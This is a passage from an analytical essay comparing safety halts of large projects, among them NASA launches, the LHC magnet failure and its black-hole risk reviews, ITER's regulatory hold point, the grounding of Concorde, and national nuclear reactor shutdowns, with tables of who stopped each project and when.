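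| Discovery launch, 2006 | Went ahead | 3 | Redesign the ramps first | Strong, because of the 2010 deadline |
| Starliner launch, 2024 | Went ahead | 21 | Wait, and keep using Crew Dragon | Strong |
| Starliner return, 2024 | Sent back empty | 21 | Bring the crew home in Crew Dragon | Weaker, since the crew could stay on the station |
| Artemis II launch, 2026 | Went ahead with a new re-entry path | 23 | Fly without a crew first, or replace the shield | Unclear |

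A recent disaster probably helped to stop Shuttle-Centaur and the Hubble mission. It didn't stop Discovery, and NASA sent Starliner back empty without one.

Having an alternative seems more important, although every case in the table had one. When NASA stopped, the alternative also preserved most of what it wanted. Crew Dragon could bring Wilmore and Williams home, and the probes could still fly later. Waiting for warm weather would have preserved Challenger's mission too, but it would have raised doubts about every winter launch. Perhaps the decision depends on how much the decision-makers expect to give up beyond the immediate delay.

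The evidence on schedule pressure is less reliable than it looks in the table. Investigators look hard for such pressure after something goes wrong, but few people study the deadlines a project faced when it was successfully halted. Still, both halts came after the original schedule had collapsed.

None of these cases properly tests an independent technical authority with a binding veto. Thiokol could object but depended on NASA for business, and the two dissenters in 2006 could object but not stop the launch. The outside reviewers of the Artemis shield agreed with NASA about the cause, so nobody learned what would have happened if they had disagreed. The Columbia board's proposal to separate technical approval from cost and schedule is still plausible, but the record does not show how often it would lead to a halt.

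NASA's record is mixed evidence for the claim about governments. NASA stopped work before harm more than once, and it could afford groundings of more than two years, which might have ruined a small company. This fits the prediction that soft budgets make pauses easier. But its managers also defended favoured projects much as the managers in the drug studies did, and public ownership gave them no obvious reason to heed warnings sooner. NASA did not end the shuttle programme after either fatal accident, and the White House set the deadline for retiring it.

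## CERN, ITER and Concorde: projects run by several countries

Managers, regulators and a government minister ordered the halts at CERN and ITER and the grounding of Concorde. None of these decisions came from a vote of the countries that had paid for the project, although a consortium's voting rule matters a great deal in theory.

### The magnet failure at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, which some people want to copy for AI, circulated the first beams in its Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. The collider speeds up two beams of particles in opposite directions around an underground ring and makes them collide. The superconducting magnets that steer the beams carry enormous currents without resistance, but only while liquid helium keeps the magnets close to absolute zero.

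CERN had not finished testing the magnets at high current when it circulated those beams. The collider was designed for beams of 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV), a measure of particle energy. *LHC Status Report* (Evans, 2008) lists seven of the ring's eight sections as ready for 5 TeV at that point and the other for only 4 TeV. On 19 September, while engineers were raising the current in that last section, a connection between two magnets failed.

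According to CERN (2008), an electric arc then punctured the helium enclosure, and helium escaped into the insulating vacuum around the magnets. Relief valves opened but couldn't let the gas out fast enough, and the pressure tore some magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor. CERN said nobody was at risk.

In October CERN expected to repair at most 29 magnets. By December it was removing 53, according to *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008). It had also decided not to run high currents anywhere in the ring until it had added more protection, although it had not seen a similar failure in any other section. The work included a new system for detecting abnormal resistance, with about 2,000 electronic units and 160 kilometres of cable. CERN also began enlarging the relief openings, eventually to 40 times their original area.

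Physics World reported in October 2008 that CERN had enough spare parts to restart in 2009 at the full 7 TeV. But the stop lasted more than a year, and CERN chose to restart at half the design energy. Lower energy needs weaker magnetic fields, so less current flows through the connections.

CERN stopped the collider itself, but the machine was broken and couldn't run, so the stop alone is weak evidence of CERN's willingness to halt. CERN did choose to add protection to the undamaged sections and to run at half the design energy. Both choices protected the machine. Another failure would have damaged more magnets and caused further delay, so a builder that cared only about its own interests would have had good reason to make the same choices. Being a consortium probably did help CERN to wait, because its member states pay regular contributions whether or not the collider is running.

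### Black holes and strange matter

Much of the public worry about the collider in 2008 was about microscopic black holes and strangelets that its collisions might create. Some people feared that the black holes could swallow the Earth, and others that strangelets, hypothetical lumps of "strange matter", might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter. CERN had physicists review these dangers in 2003 and again in 2008, and it never paused the project because of them.

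The main argument for safety is older than either review. In 1999, when a smaller collider called RHIC was about to start on Long Island, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature. These fast particles have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* adds that if collisions in interstellar space produced dangerous strangelets, the clouds that form new stars would have swept them up, and astronomers would probably have noticed the effects.

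*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) applies the same reasoning to CERN's collider, whose collisions are less energetic than some that cosmic rays cause in the atmosphere. It makes two arguments about black holes. Theory predicts that any microscopic black hole would decay through Hawking radiation before it reached the detector walls. If the theory is wrong and such black holes are stable, cosmic rays should have been making them for billions of years, yet the Earth and stars have survived.

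This second argument is incomplete if it relies on the Earth alone. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass through the planet, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. The reviewers also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop much faster objects than the Earth can. The survival of these stars implies that stable black holes either don't form or grow too slowly to matter. It is also better evidence than the Earth's survival, because nobody would be here to discuss the question if the Earth had been destroyed.

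Critics have mostly accepted that the calculations give a tiny probability and asked how far anyone should trust them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate is really the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is correct. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

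where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who helped to write the 2008 review, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of disaster is one in a million. The total is then about 10⁻⁹, and Mangano's figure contributes almost nothing to it. With eight billion people on Earth, that is an expected loss of eight lives.

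Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Lowering that estimate from one in a million to one in a trillion cuts the expected loss from eight lives to less than a hundred-thousandth of a life. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the feared event likely, and there was never any positive evidence that black holes would grow or that strangelets would spread.

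Having more than one argument helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If the arguments from Hawking radiation and from surviving stars each had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only one time in a million. But the same small community of physicists produced and checked both, so a shared mistake is more likely than that.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argues that courts faced with physics they can't follow could still ask who reviewed the risks and what the reviewers stood to lose. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider worked at CERN, and most other people with the knowledge to check it worked in a field whose members badly wanted the collider. Expert opinion had also changed over the preceding decade. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea that RHIC might produce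 black holes as not credible, but by 2008 CERN's reviewers were analysing the possibility that the new collider would produce them. RHIC is much less powerful, so Wilczek need not have been wrong.

CERN replies that the case for safety depends on astronomical observations as well as theory. The 2008 review checked the 2003 conclusions against newer experimental results and found that even stable black holes would present "no conceivable danger". CERN also had the review examined by its Scientific Policy Committee, whose members come from outside the laboratory, and the committee endorsed it. This partly answers the complaint about CERN's own staff, but not Johnson's wider point, because the committee's members were physicists too.

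Opponents also went to court. A US federal court dismissed one request for an injunction for lack of jurisdiction, and Johnson found that no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. Intergovernmental organisations are usually immune from suits in national courts, so courts are a weaker check on a consortium than on a company.

CERN was probably right to run the collider, since the astronomical evidence is strong and a pause would not obviously have produced anything better. If so, the decision doesn't count against CERN. The process is more troubling, because CERN chose who would review the danger and then decided for itself whether their answer was good enough. It would have needed a better procedure if the physics had been less clear.

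### The ITER hold point

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Europe is paying almost half the cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally. The reactor is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas inside a doughnut-shaped steel chamber called the vacuum vessel. Fusion will produce intense radiation that will make the surrounding materials radioactive, and the fuel includes tritium, which is itself radioactive.

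The members put ITER under French nuclear law, so a single national regulator can hold up a project that 35 countries are building. In 2013 the regulator, then called ASN, set several hold points, which ITER could not pass without its permission. ITER applied in February 2021 to start assembling the tokamak. On 25 January 2022, a week before its deadline, ASN refused permission.

ASN's refusal letter (2022) gives several grounds. ITER expected its reactor to produce more neutrons than the design allowed for, and its radiation maps did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time. ASN therefore could not confirm that workers in neighbouring rooms would be safe. ITER had also not finished designing the shielding. Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight, a very severe earthquake and known damage, including places where the concrete base had come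 away from its earthquake bearings. The first two sectors of the vacuum vessel had the wrong dimensions, so ASN doubted that the planned methods for welding them and checking the welds would work.

The radiation and weight problems were connected, because if workers needed more protection, ITER might have to add shielding, which would put more load on a part of the base it had already poured. ASN had allowed ITER to pour that part in 2014 on the understanding that ITER would later prove the base could carry the load. ASN now asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and warned ITER against making changes to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to undo.

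ITER's managers expected only a short delay. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, explained that the hold prevented ITER from welding the first two sectors together, a step it regarded as irreversible, but had not yet affected the schedule. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reports that Alain Bécoulet, another senior ITER official, expected ASN to lift the hold by early autumn. ITER lowered the first sector into the assembly pit in May 2022.

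By the end of that year, ITER had announced that the sectors and the thermal shields needed repair. The shields' cooling pipes had corroded and cracked. ITER's *Machine assembly* dates the discovery of the first leaks to November 2021, before ASN's letter. ASN's report for 2022 criticised "a lack of safety culture" in ITER's handling of some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sectors. In 2023 ITER took the first sector back out of the pit, and work on the tokamak stopped while ITER arranged repairs.

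ASN therefore blocked the irreversible step, but ITER's own manufacturing faults stopped the work. Even without the hold, ITER might have found that it needed to make repairs before welding, since the second sector was months from being ready. Still, ASN identified the problem with the sectors' dimensions as a reason to wait while ITER's managers were talking about a delay of a few months. The case is good evidence for hold points but much weaker evidence that a consortium will stop itself.

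ITER has since changed both the machine and how it plans to show that the machine is safe. It will line the vessel with tungsten instead of beryllium. Bécoulet has explained that welding the sectors together one at a time inside the pit came to seem too difficult, and ITER now plans to put all nine in place before welding them. It has also given up on producing a complete safety case at the start. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ITER wants to make this argument in stages, using what it learns in each phase of operation to justify the next.

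In its report for 2024, ASN accepts this staged approach as suitable for an experiment, because some of the necessary data will not exist until the reactor has run at lower power. But it warns that ITER might complete one stage and then be unable to show that the next is safe. Having spent even more by then, the members might press the regulator to accept a weaker argument. ASN's report for 2023 describes a plan for another hold point after a first period of fusion at reduced power. The safety of the staged approach will probably depend on whether the regulator could really refuse to let the project continue at that point.

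In April 2026 the regulator, now called ASNR, exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). Those rules suit fission reactors, where pressure is the main load, whereas magnetic forces largely determine how strong ITER's vessel must be. The change seems technically reasonable, and ASNR still oversees the vessel's design and manufacture. But ITER must now propose the replacement criteria itself, and ITER (2026) reports that its governing council welcomed the savings in time and money.

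Construction is moving quickly again and is about six months ahead of the schedule ITER adopted in 2024, which aims for a first phase of fusion in 2035. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that ITER lowered the seventh of nine sector modules into place on 25 and 26 November 2026 and expects to install the last two by spring 2027. ITER still needs ASNR's permission to join the sectors. ASNR's report for 2025 states that ITER planned to apply in 2026 and that it was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many technical changes.

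All nine modules could be in the pit before ASNR decides on the welding. ITER can remove a module, as it did in 2023, but removing nine would cost far more. A hold point protects against an irreversible step only if the work allowed before it doesn't make refusal too expensive. ASNR's decision will provide more evidence about whether ITER's hold point meets that condition.

### Two airlines and one crash

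France and Britain developed Concorde together, but by 2000 the two airlines that flew it and their regulators made the practical decisions. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed shortly after take-off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Air France stopped flying its other Concordes. British Airways cancelled two flights and resumed service the next day.

This is close to a controlled comparison, since both airlines flew the same aircraft and learned of the same crash on the same day, but they differed in other ways that matter. Air France had lost its own passengers and crew just outside Paris. British Airways had more to lose by stopping, because it owned seven of the 12 Concordes still in service, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'World's favorite airline' flys a little slower*. Air France still belonged mainly to the French state,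 while British Airways was a private company.

It is unclear who grounded Air France's Concordes. Learmount, Doyle and Moxon wrote in FlightGlobal that the airline acted on the orders of the transport minister, Jean-Claude Gayssot. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Concorde Redemption* says that the airline's head, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, grounded the fleet immediately, and that Gayssot then declared that Concorde would not fly until investigators had fully explained the accident. If Smithsonian is right, the airline stopped the flights itself and the minister made it harder to resume them. Gayssot's role is also hard to classify, because his government was both the airline's main owner and the authority over French aviation.

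The Irish Times' *BA Concorde fleet grounded following notice of withdrawal of airworthiness certificate* reports that British Airways had its regulators' support when it resumed Concorde flights. NNBW's *And then there were none* quotes its chief executive, Rod Eddington, later defending the decision by pointing to 25 years of service and 50,000 flights. That record was good evidence that fatal accidents were rare, but weaker evidence that the aircraft could survive a particular kind of damage, because only the flights that had suffered such damage tested that.

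Investigators found that a tyre had burst, probably after running over a piece of metal, and that a 4.5-kilogram lump of the tyre had ruptured a fuel tank. This danger was common to the whole fleet, though Spinetta and others had at first suspected an engine fire. British Airways stopped flying Concorde on 15 August, the day it learned that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority was about to suspend the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, according to The Independent's *British Airways Grounds Concorde Fleet* (2000). The authority withdrew the certificate the next morning, when French and British investigators jointly recommended suspension.

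British Airways had therefore spent three weeks flying an aircraft that a single burst tyre could destroy. The airline flew Concorde once a day in each direction that August, so it made roughly 40 flights between the crash and the suspension. If one crash in more than 50,000 flights was a fair guide, the chance of another in that time was below one in a thousand. Eddington's decision carried a small risk, but the passengers on those flights shared it without knowing what had caused the crash.

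Neither airline grounded Concorde before the crash, and British Airways did so only when an outside authority was about to force it to. The comparison suggests that a state-controlled operator may stop sooner than a private one, though an airline that has just lost an aircraft would probably stop sooner whoever owned it. The joint investigation worked better than the project's joint ownership might suggest. France had grounded Concorde while Britain kept flying it, but that disagreement ended within days once the two countries' investigators agreed about the tyre.

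The suspension was temporary, because the Civil Aviation Authority wanted measures against the danger from burst tyres before Concorde flew again. Both airlines returned the aircraft to service in November 2001, after engineers lined the fuel tanks and fitted stronger tyres. They retired it in 2003 because too few people were buying tickets and maintenance was becoming more expensive. The crash may have helped drive customers away, and How It Works' *The end of Concorde* calls it "arguably the death knell" for the aircraft. But no regulator ordered the retirement, and the airlines were cutting their losses, so it does not count as a cancellation on safety grounds.

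## National nuclear programmes

State agencies, private utilities and single-plant companies have all owned nuclear reactors, and voters, governments, regulators and operators have all stopped some. This makes it easier than in space flight to distinguish the owner from whoever ordered the halt.

### Halts by voters

Austria's parliament voted unanimously to build the country's first nuclear power station. A joint venture of power companies, most of them publicly owned, completed the plant at Zwentendorf for about 5.2 billion schillings (roughly €1.4 billion today). After large demonstrations in 1977, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government held a referendum on starting it. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% of voters voted against it. The plant never ran, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month.

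The voters stopped the plant before it had caused any harm but after the builders had spent nearly all the money, which is rare. But safety may not have decided the result. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if they rejected the plant, so people who disliked the government had a reason to vote no regardless of their views on reactors. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so about 15,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result.

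Italy's state electricity company, Enel, was still expanding its nuclear programme when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy* notes that parliament had adopted a plan for more reactors a month earlier, and that a national energy conference in 1987 generally favoured continuing. A referendum that November concerned narrower matters, such as who could choose sites for new reactors, and not directly whether to close existing ones, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. It closed one reactor that December, converted a nearly complete plant to burn other fuels, and decided in July 1990 to shut the last two for good.

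Italy also halted its nuclear programme without having had a serious accident at any of its own reactors. It still depends on imported nuclear power for about 5% of its electricity.

When a later Italian government planned new reactors, more than 94% of voters rejected them in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. But on 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a law on new reactors, by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. It does not authorise anyone to build a reactor (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*).

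### Halts by governments

Germany's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors in late 2010. Days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, the government took the seven oldest out of service. These and an eighth, already offline for repairs, never restarted. A law passed that summer set closing dates for the remaining nine, and the last three shut on 15 April 2023.

The reactors belonged to E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall, which also sold electricity from coal, gas and other sources. The companies could survive the loss of their reactors, and EnBW and Vattenfall had public owners, but none of the four offered to close its reactors early on safety grounds. Several went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

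The Fukushima accident had not made Germany's reactors more dangerous. In May 2011 the government's Reactor Safety Commission judged them fairly robust against floods and loss of power. But Fukushima gave people some reason to trust such judgements less, since Japan also had capable engineers. The accident also came just before an election in Baden-Württemberg, which Chancellor Angela Merkel's party lost to a coalition led by the Greens. Safety and political motives are about as hard to separate in this case as they were for the American supersonic transport.

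Taiwan's Lungmen plant is a better test of whether a government will stop its own project, because the builder was the state-owned Taiwan Power Company. Chen Shui-bian won the presidency in 2000 after promising to reconsider the plant, and the cabinet halted construction on 27 October that year. The opposition, which controlled more than two-thirds of the legislature, demanded that work resume.

The constitutional court ruled that the cabinet could not withhold money for such an important policy without reporting to the legislature, according to the Judicial Yuan's *Withholding of the Fourth Nuclear Power Plant Budget Case* (2001). It did not decide whether Taiwan needed the plant. The legislature then voted against the halt, and work resumed on 14 February 2001. Contractors had been idle for 111 days, but the stoppage delayed the plant by 576 days. Taiwan's legislature kept the project going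 with the same power over spending that the US Congress used to stop the Superconducting Super Collider.

The second halt, which lasted, came in April 2014, after protesters blocked streets in Taipei and a former party leader, Lin Yi-hsiung, went on hunger strike against the Lungmen plant. The ruling Kuomintang party had long supported the plant, but its government agreed to stop work on both nearly complete reactors (Focus Taiwan, *Government halts fourth nuclear plant construction*, 2014). The first reactor passed its safety tests later that year, so public opposition seems to have mattered more than any particular defect.

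The pause at Lungmen gradually became a cancellation. A new government decided in 2018 to close the plant permanently, and in 2019 Taipower ruled out starting it. By then the project had cost almost NT$300 billion ($9.9 billion), according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Taiwan*. Taipower would have needed another six to seven years to start commercial operation, and General Electric no longer made many of the ageing parts. In December 2021 about 53% of voters rejected a proposal to restart construction.

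Taiwan closed its last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025 but may now reopen it. On 28 November 2026 about 62% of voters voted to use nuclear power and end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The vote does not authorise a restart. Taipower applied in March to restart Maanshan, and the economy minister has said that it could operate from 2028. The regulator finished reviewing the plan in September but requires more safety inspections and earthquake assessments, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).

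The ruling party had already softened its position. In October President Lai Ching-te called for a "professional assessment" of nuclear power (quoted in Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should not rule out nuclear power as energy option*, 2026). Supporters of the referendum talked mainly about affordable power for chip factories and AI.

### Halts by regulators

On 13 March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five reactors to shut down because of a mistake in calculating how an earthquake would strain their pipes. The reactors were Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee and the two at Surry. None had suffered an accident, and the order came two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, which changed American attitudes to nuclear power.

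An earthquake shakes pipes horizontally and vertically at the same time. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a program that added the two loads with their signs, so they could partly cancel. If the horizontal load was 10 and the vertical load was −7, the program gave a total of 3. But nobody can rely on the two loads opposing each other in a real earthquake. An NRC notice explains that engineers should either ignore the signs, which gives 17, or take the square root of the sum of the squares:

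√(10² + 7²) ≈ 12.2

In this invented example, the program gives only about a quarter of the second figure. Devanney writes in *without regard to economic and social*, a commentary on the order, that the real designs allowed for between a third and a sixth of the proper load.

According to the NRC, Beaver Valley's owner explained the discrepancy to its staff at a meeting on 8 March. Over the next few days, reviewers at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston found new calculations in which the stress on some pipes exceeded the permitted limit. The NRC issued the order five days after the meeting. The regulator shared some of the responsibility because, as it later told Congress, it had issued no specific guidance on combining the loads when it first reviewed the plants.

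Stone & Webster's witnesses argued in Congress for milder measures, such as running the reactors at lower power, keeping an earthquake watch or adding staff. The NRC (1979) defended the shutdown in a letter to Representative John Dingell, arguing that nobody could be sure the plants would shut down safely in an earthquake. The halt ended plant by plant as engineers redid the calculations. There were more than 200 computer runs to check, and the NRC thought that Maine Yankee might restart at the end of April and the others by early June if all went well.

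The critics' argument deserves some weight. If an earthquake strong enough to break the pipes happened once in 1,000 years, the chance of such an earthquake in any three-month period would be 1 in 4,000. Other power stations had to replace about four gigawatts in the meantime, which also had drawbacks. But the regulator did not yet know how weak the pipes were, and it had a clear way to find out.

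The five reactors had several kinds of owner. New York's state power authority owned FitzPatrick, and Maine Yankee belonged to a company with no other plant. The regulator acted so quickly that nobody learned which owners would have stopped voluntarily. But the case suggests that a private utility will sometimes report an expensive mistake, at least when a regulator is already asking questions.

In March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. The company was a private utility with other power stations, so it could afford the lost output, but its managers had let the problem continue. The NRC allowed a restart in 1989, after the company had replaced senior managers and retrained its operators.

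### Operators that stopped themselves

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut down all five of its working reactors in 1985. It shut down the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March after a series of operating problems. In August it shut down the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee because it could not document that electrical equipment would keep working in the heat and steam of an accident.

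The TVA shut down Sequoyah and Browns Ferry voluntarily, without a regulator's order or a recent fatal accident. But the NRC had repeatedly criticised and fined it, and a federal deadline for the Sequoyah documents was a few months away. In September the NRC demanded a full account of the TVA's management before any restart, so the TVA could no longer end the shutdowns on its own. Sequoyah returned to service in 1988, and the last Browns Ferry reactor in 2007.

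The TVA, a federal agency with many coal-fired and hydroelectric stations, could do without its reactors for years. This supports the prediction that public owners can sustain long pauses. It is weaker evidence that they will pause without pressure, since the TVA would probably have been ordered to stop if it had carried on.

The US Department of Energy owned the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The chemical company DuPont ran them under contract, and the NRC had no authority over them. In August 1988 operators had trouble restarting the P reactor, and its power rose unexpectedly. The department then kept P and the two other working reactors, K and L, shut down while it investigated.

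Outside pressure preceded the shutdown here too. Reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences questioned the reactors' emergency cooling in 1987, and the department reduced the reactors' power. A few weeks after the shutdown, Congress released a DuPont memo that listed 30 serious incidents over nearly three decades. The incidents became national news and made a quick restart much harder.

The pause cut off the department's source of new tritium, which it considered vital. Tritium boosts the explosion in a warhead and decays by about 5.5% a year, so the weapons needed regular new supplies. The department spent more than a billion dollars preparing the K reactor to run again and briefly restarted it in 1992. By then the Cold War had ended and the United States could recover tritium from weapons it was dismantling, and the department soon gave up on the reactor. Safety caused the pause, but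 the fall in demand for tritium probably explains why it became permanent.

This case is some of the best evidence that a state agency can stop a military project before a disaster. It is also a warning about self-regulation, because the agency and its contractor had run the reactors for decades with little outside scrutiny.

### Reactors that kept running

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, the worst accident in the nuclear industry's history, destroyed the fourth of the plant's four reactors. The Soviet authorities evacuated the surrounding area but restarted the first two reactors before the end of the year. They restarted the third, which shared a building with the destroyed one, in December 1987. Engineers changed the control rods and fuel to make another runaway reaction less likely, but the reactors were of the same type as the destroyed one and still lacked the strong containment building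 that most Western reactors had.

A fire in October 1991 permanently shut down Chernobyl's second reactor. Ukraine had planned to close the whole plant but changed its mind in 1993 because it was short of energy. In 1995 it agreed to close the plant after the G7 group of rich countries and the European Commission offered to help pay for closure and for other sources of power. In the continuation inequality, this offer increased A, the value to the owner of stopping. Ukraine shut the first reactor in 1996 and the third on 15 December 2000.

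Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a warning before the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2002 a Japanese government panel said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off the Pacific coast, including off Fukushima. It estimated a chance of about 20% that an earthquake capable of causing such a tsunami would occur somewhere along the trench within 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach up to 15.7 metres. The company had designed the plant's protection for waves of less than six metres.

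TEPCO's managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method behind the company's tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi, and did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled its backup power. Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people fled.

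The estimate looks more certain now than it did in 2008. Many experts doubted the panel's assumption, and Japanese courts acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges thought the estimate too unreliable to require a shutdown. But TEPCO could have kept the plant open and still made rooms watertight or put spare generators on higher ground while it waited for the study.

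TEPCO had many other power stations, so reliance on one plant does not explain its decision. But it was losing money because a 2007 earthquake had shut Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest nuclear plant. Tohoku Electric, another private utility, had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground. Onagawa was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake, but it shut down safely. The two companies had the same legal form and broadly the same regulator, which suggests that individual managers' judgement can matter more than the owner's legal form.

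### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's other reactors stopped without a single order to close them all. The law required each reactor to stop for inspection about once every 13 months. After the accident, the national government demanded extra tests before restarts, and local leaders withheld their consent. The last reactor stopped in May 2012. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 until September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

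The inspection rule gave several bodies a chance to block a reactor's restart after routine maintenance, so Sah and Stiglitz's model would predict the long halt. The regulator could refuse permission, and utilities by custom also sought the local governor's agreement. Courts sometimes blocked reactors that had both.

Japan's parliament created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in 2012. The old one had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new authority issued stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted at Sendai in August 2015. The authority's approvals are weaker evidence of its independence than its 2024 decision to refuse permission for a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

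*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident had restarted by June 2026. They include one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which TEPCO still runs. The authority barred the company from operating that plant between 2021 and 2023 because of poor security. TEPCO has since added filtered vents and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions, both lessons from the accident.

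High demand for electricity and an oil crisis are now putting pressure on Japan to restart its reactors. A lack of storage for used fuel could cause the next halts. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two other plants will run out of space in about five years, and Japan has no permanent disposal site.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility, announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, in 1966 and expected to spend about $75 million. By the time it gave up the plant in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion. The plant was complete and had run at low power in tests, but it never operated commercially.

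Ross and Staw (*Organizational Escalation and Exit*, 1993) used Shoreham to study escalation of commitment in a whole organisation, because nearly all earlier research had concerned individuals. They argue that the reasons for continuing a project change as it ages. At first, the forecasts look good. When results disappoint, managers who have defended the project want to protect their reputations. Later, the organisation itself depends on the project, and outsiders such as contractors, lenders and government departments want it to continue. By then, replacing one stubborn manager may achieve little.

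Some of LILCO's persistence also made financial sense. New York's regulators generally let a utility charge customers for a power station only once it was in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has spent $4 billion on a plant and needs another $0.5 billion to finish it. If it could recover $4 billion from customers by finishing but only $1 billion by abandoning the plant, finishing would net $3.5 billion, compared with $1 billion for stopping. Because the rules tied LILCO's future income to its past spending, the company had a sound reason to take that spending into account, but the public, which would have to pay, did not.

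Local government made it impossible for LILCO to finish on those terms. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required a workable plan for evacuating people near a reactor. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that that part of Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO wrote its own plan and kept fighting for a licence, even though the dispute and the plant's cost had brought it close to bankruptcy.

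In 1989 LILCO agreed to hand the plant to a state authority for one dollar in return for the state's permission to raise its prices. The NRC granted a full operating licence a few weeks later. Suffolk County and the state therefore stopped a plant that the safety regulator was prepared to approve, and did so before it caused any harm. By then LILCO had spent almost the full cost of building it, and customers bore much of the loss.

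As at Chernobyl, the owner agreed to stop after someone offered it a less costly way to do so. Owners normally keep bad projects going when they expect someone else to cover their losses (a soft budget constraint), but a promise to cover part of the loss can also help end a project. The risk is that other builders will expect the same help.

### Who stopped the reactors, and for how long

The table lists the main halts. "Harm" means a serious accident at the same plant unless the entry says otherwise.

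| Case | Owner | Who stopped it | Before or after harm | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Mostly public power companies | Voters | Before | No |
| Italy, 1987–90 | State company | Government, after a referendum | Before, but after Chernobyl | In law only, in 2026 |
| Germany, 2011–23 | Large utilities, some publicly owned | Government | Before, but after Fukushima | No |
| Lungmen, 2000 | State company | Government | Before | Yes, in 2001 |
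| Lungmen, 2014 | State company | Government, after protests | Before, but after Fukushima | No |
| Five US reactors, 1979 | Private utilities, a state authority and a one-plant company | Regulator | Before | Yes |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Private utility | Regulator | Before | Yes, from 1989 |
| TVA, 1985 | Federal agency | The agency, under pressure | Before | Yes, from 1988 |
| Savannah River, 1988 | Federal agency | The agency, under pressure | Before | Briefly, in 1992 |
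| Chernobyl's other reactors, 1991–2000 | State | A fire, then the government with foreign help | After | No |
| Japan's other reactors, 2011–12 | Mostly private utilities | Government and local leaders | Before, but after Fukushima | Partly |
| Shoreham, 1989 | Private utility | County and state governments | Before | No |

Regulators mostly paused nuclear projects, while voters and governments mostly cancelled them. A regulator has to identify a fault and can lift the pause when the owner corrects it. People who object to nuclear power in general can't easily name a repair that would satisfy them. This makes regulators better suited to halts that depend on evidence, but it doesn't show that their decisions are always right.

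The owners in the table rarely stopped without outside pressure. The two that came closest to doing so were federal agencies, which slightly supports the claim about governments. But two cases are weak evidence, especially since state owners also restarted Chernobyl and kept building Lungmen after its first halt.

### Deaths caused by closing reactors

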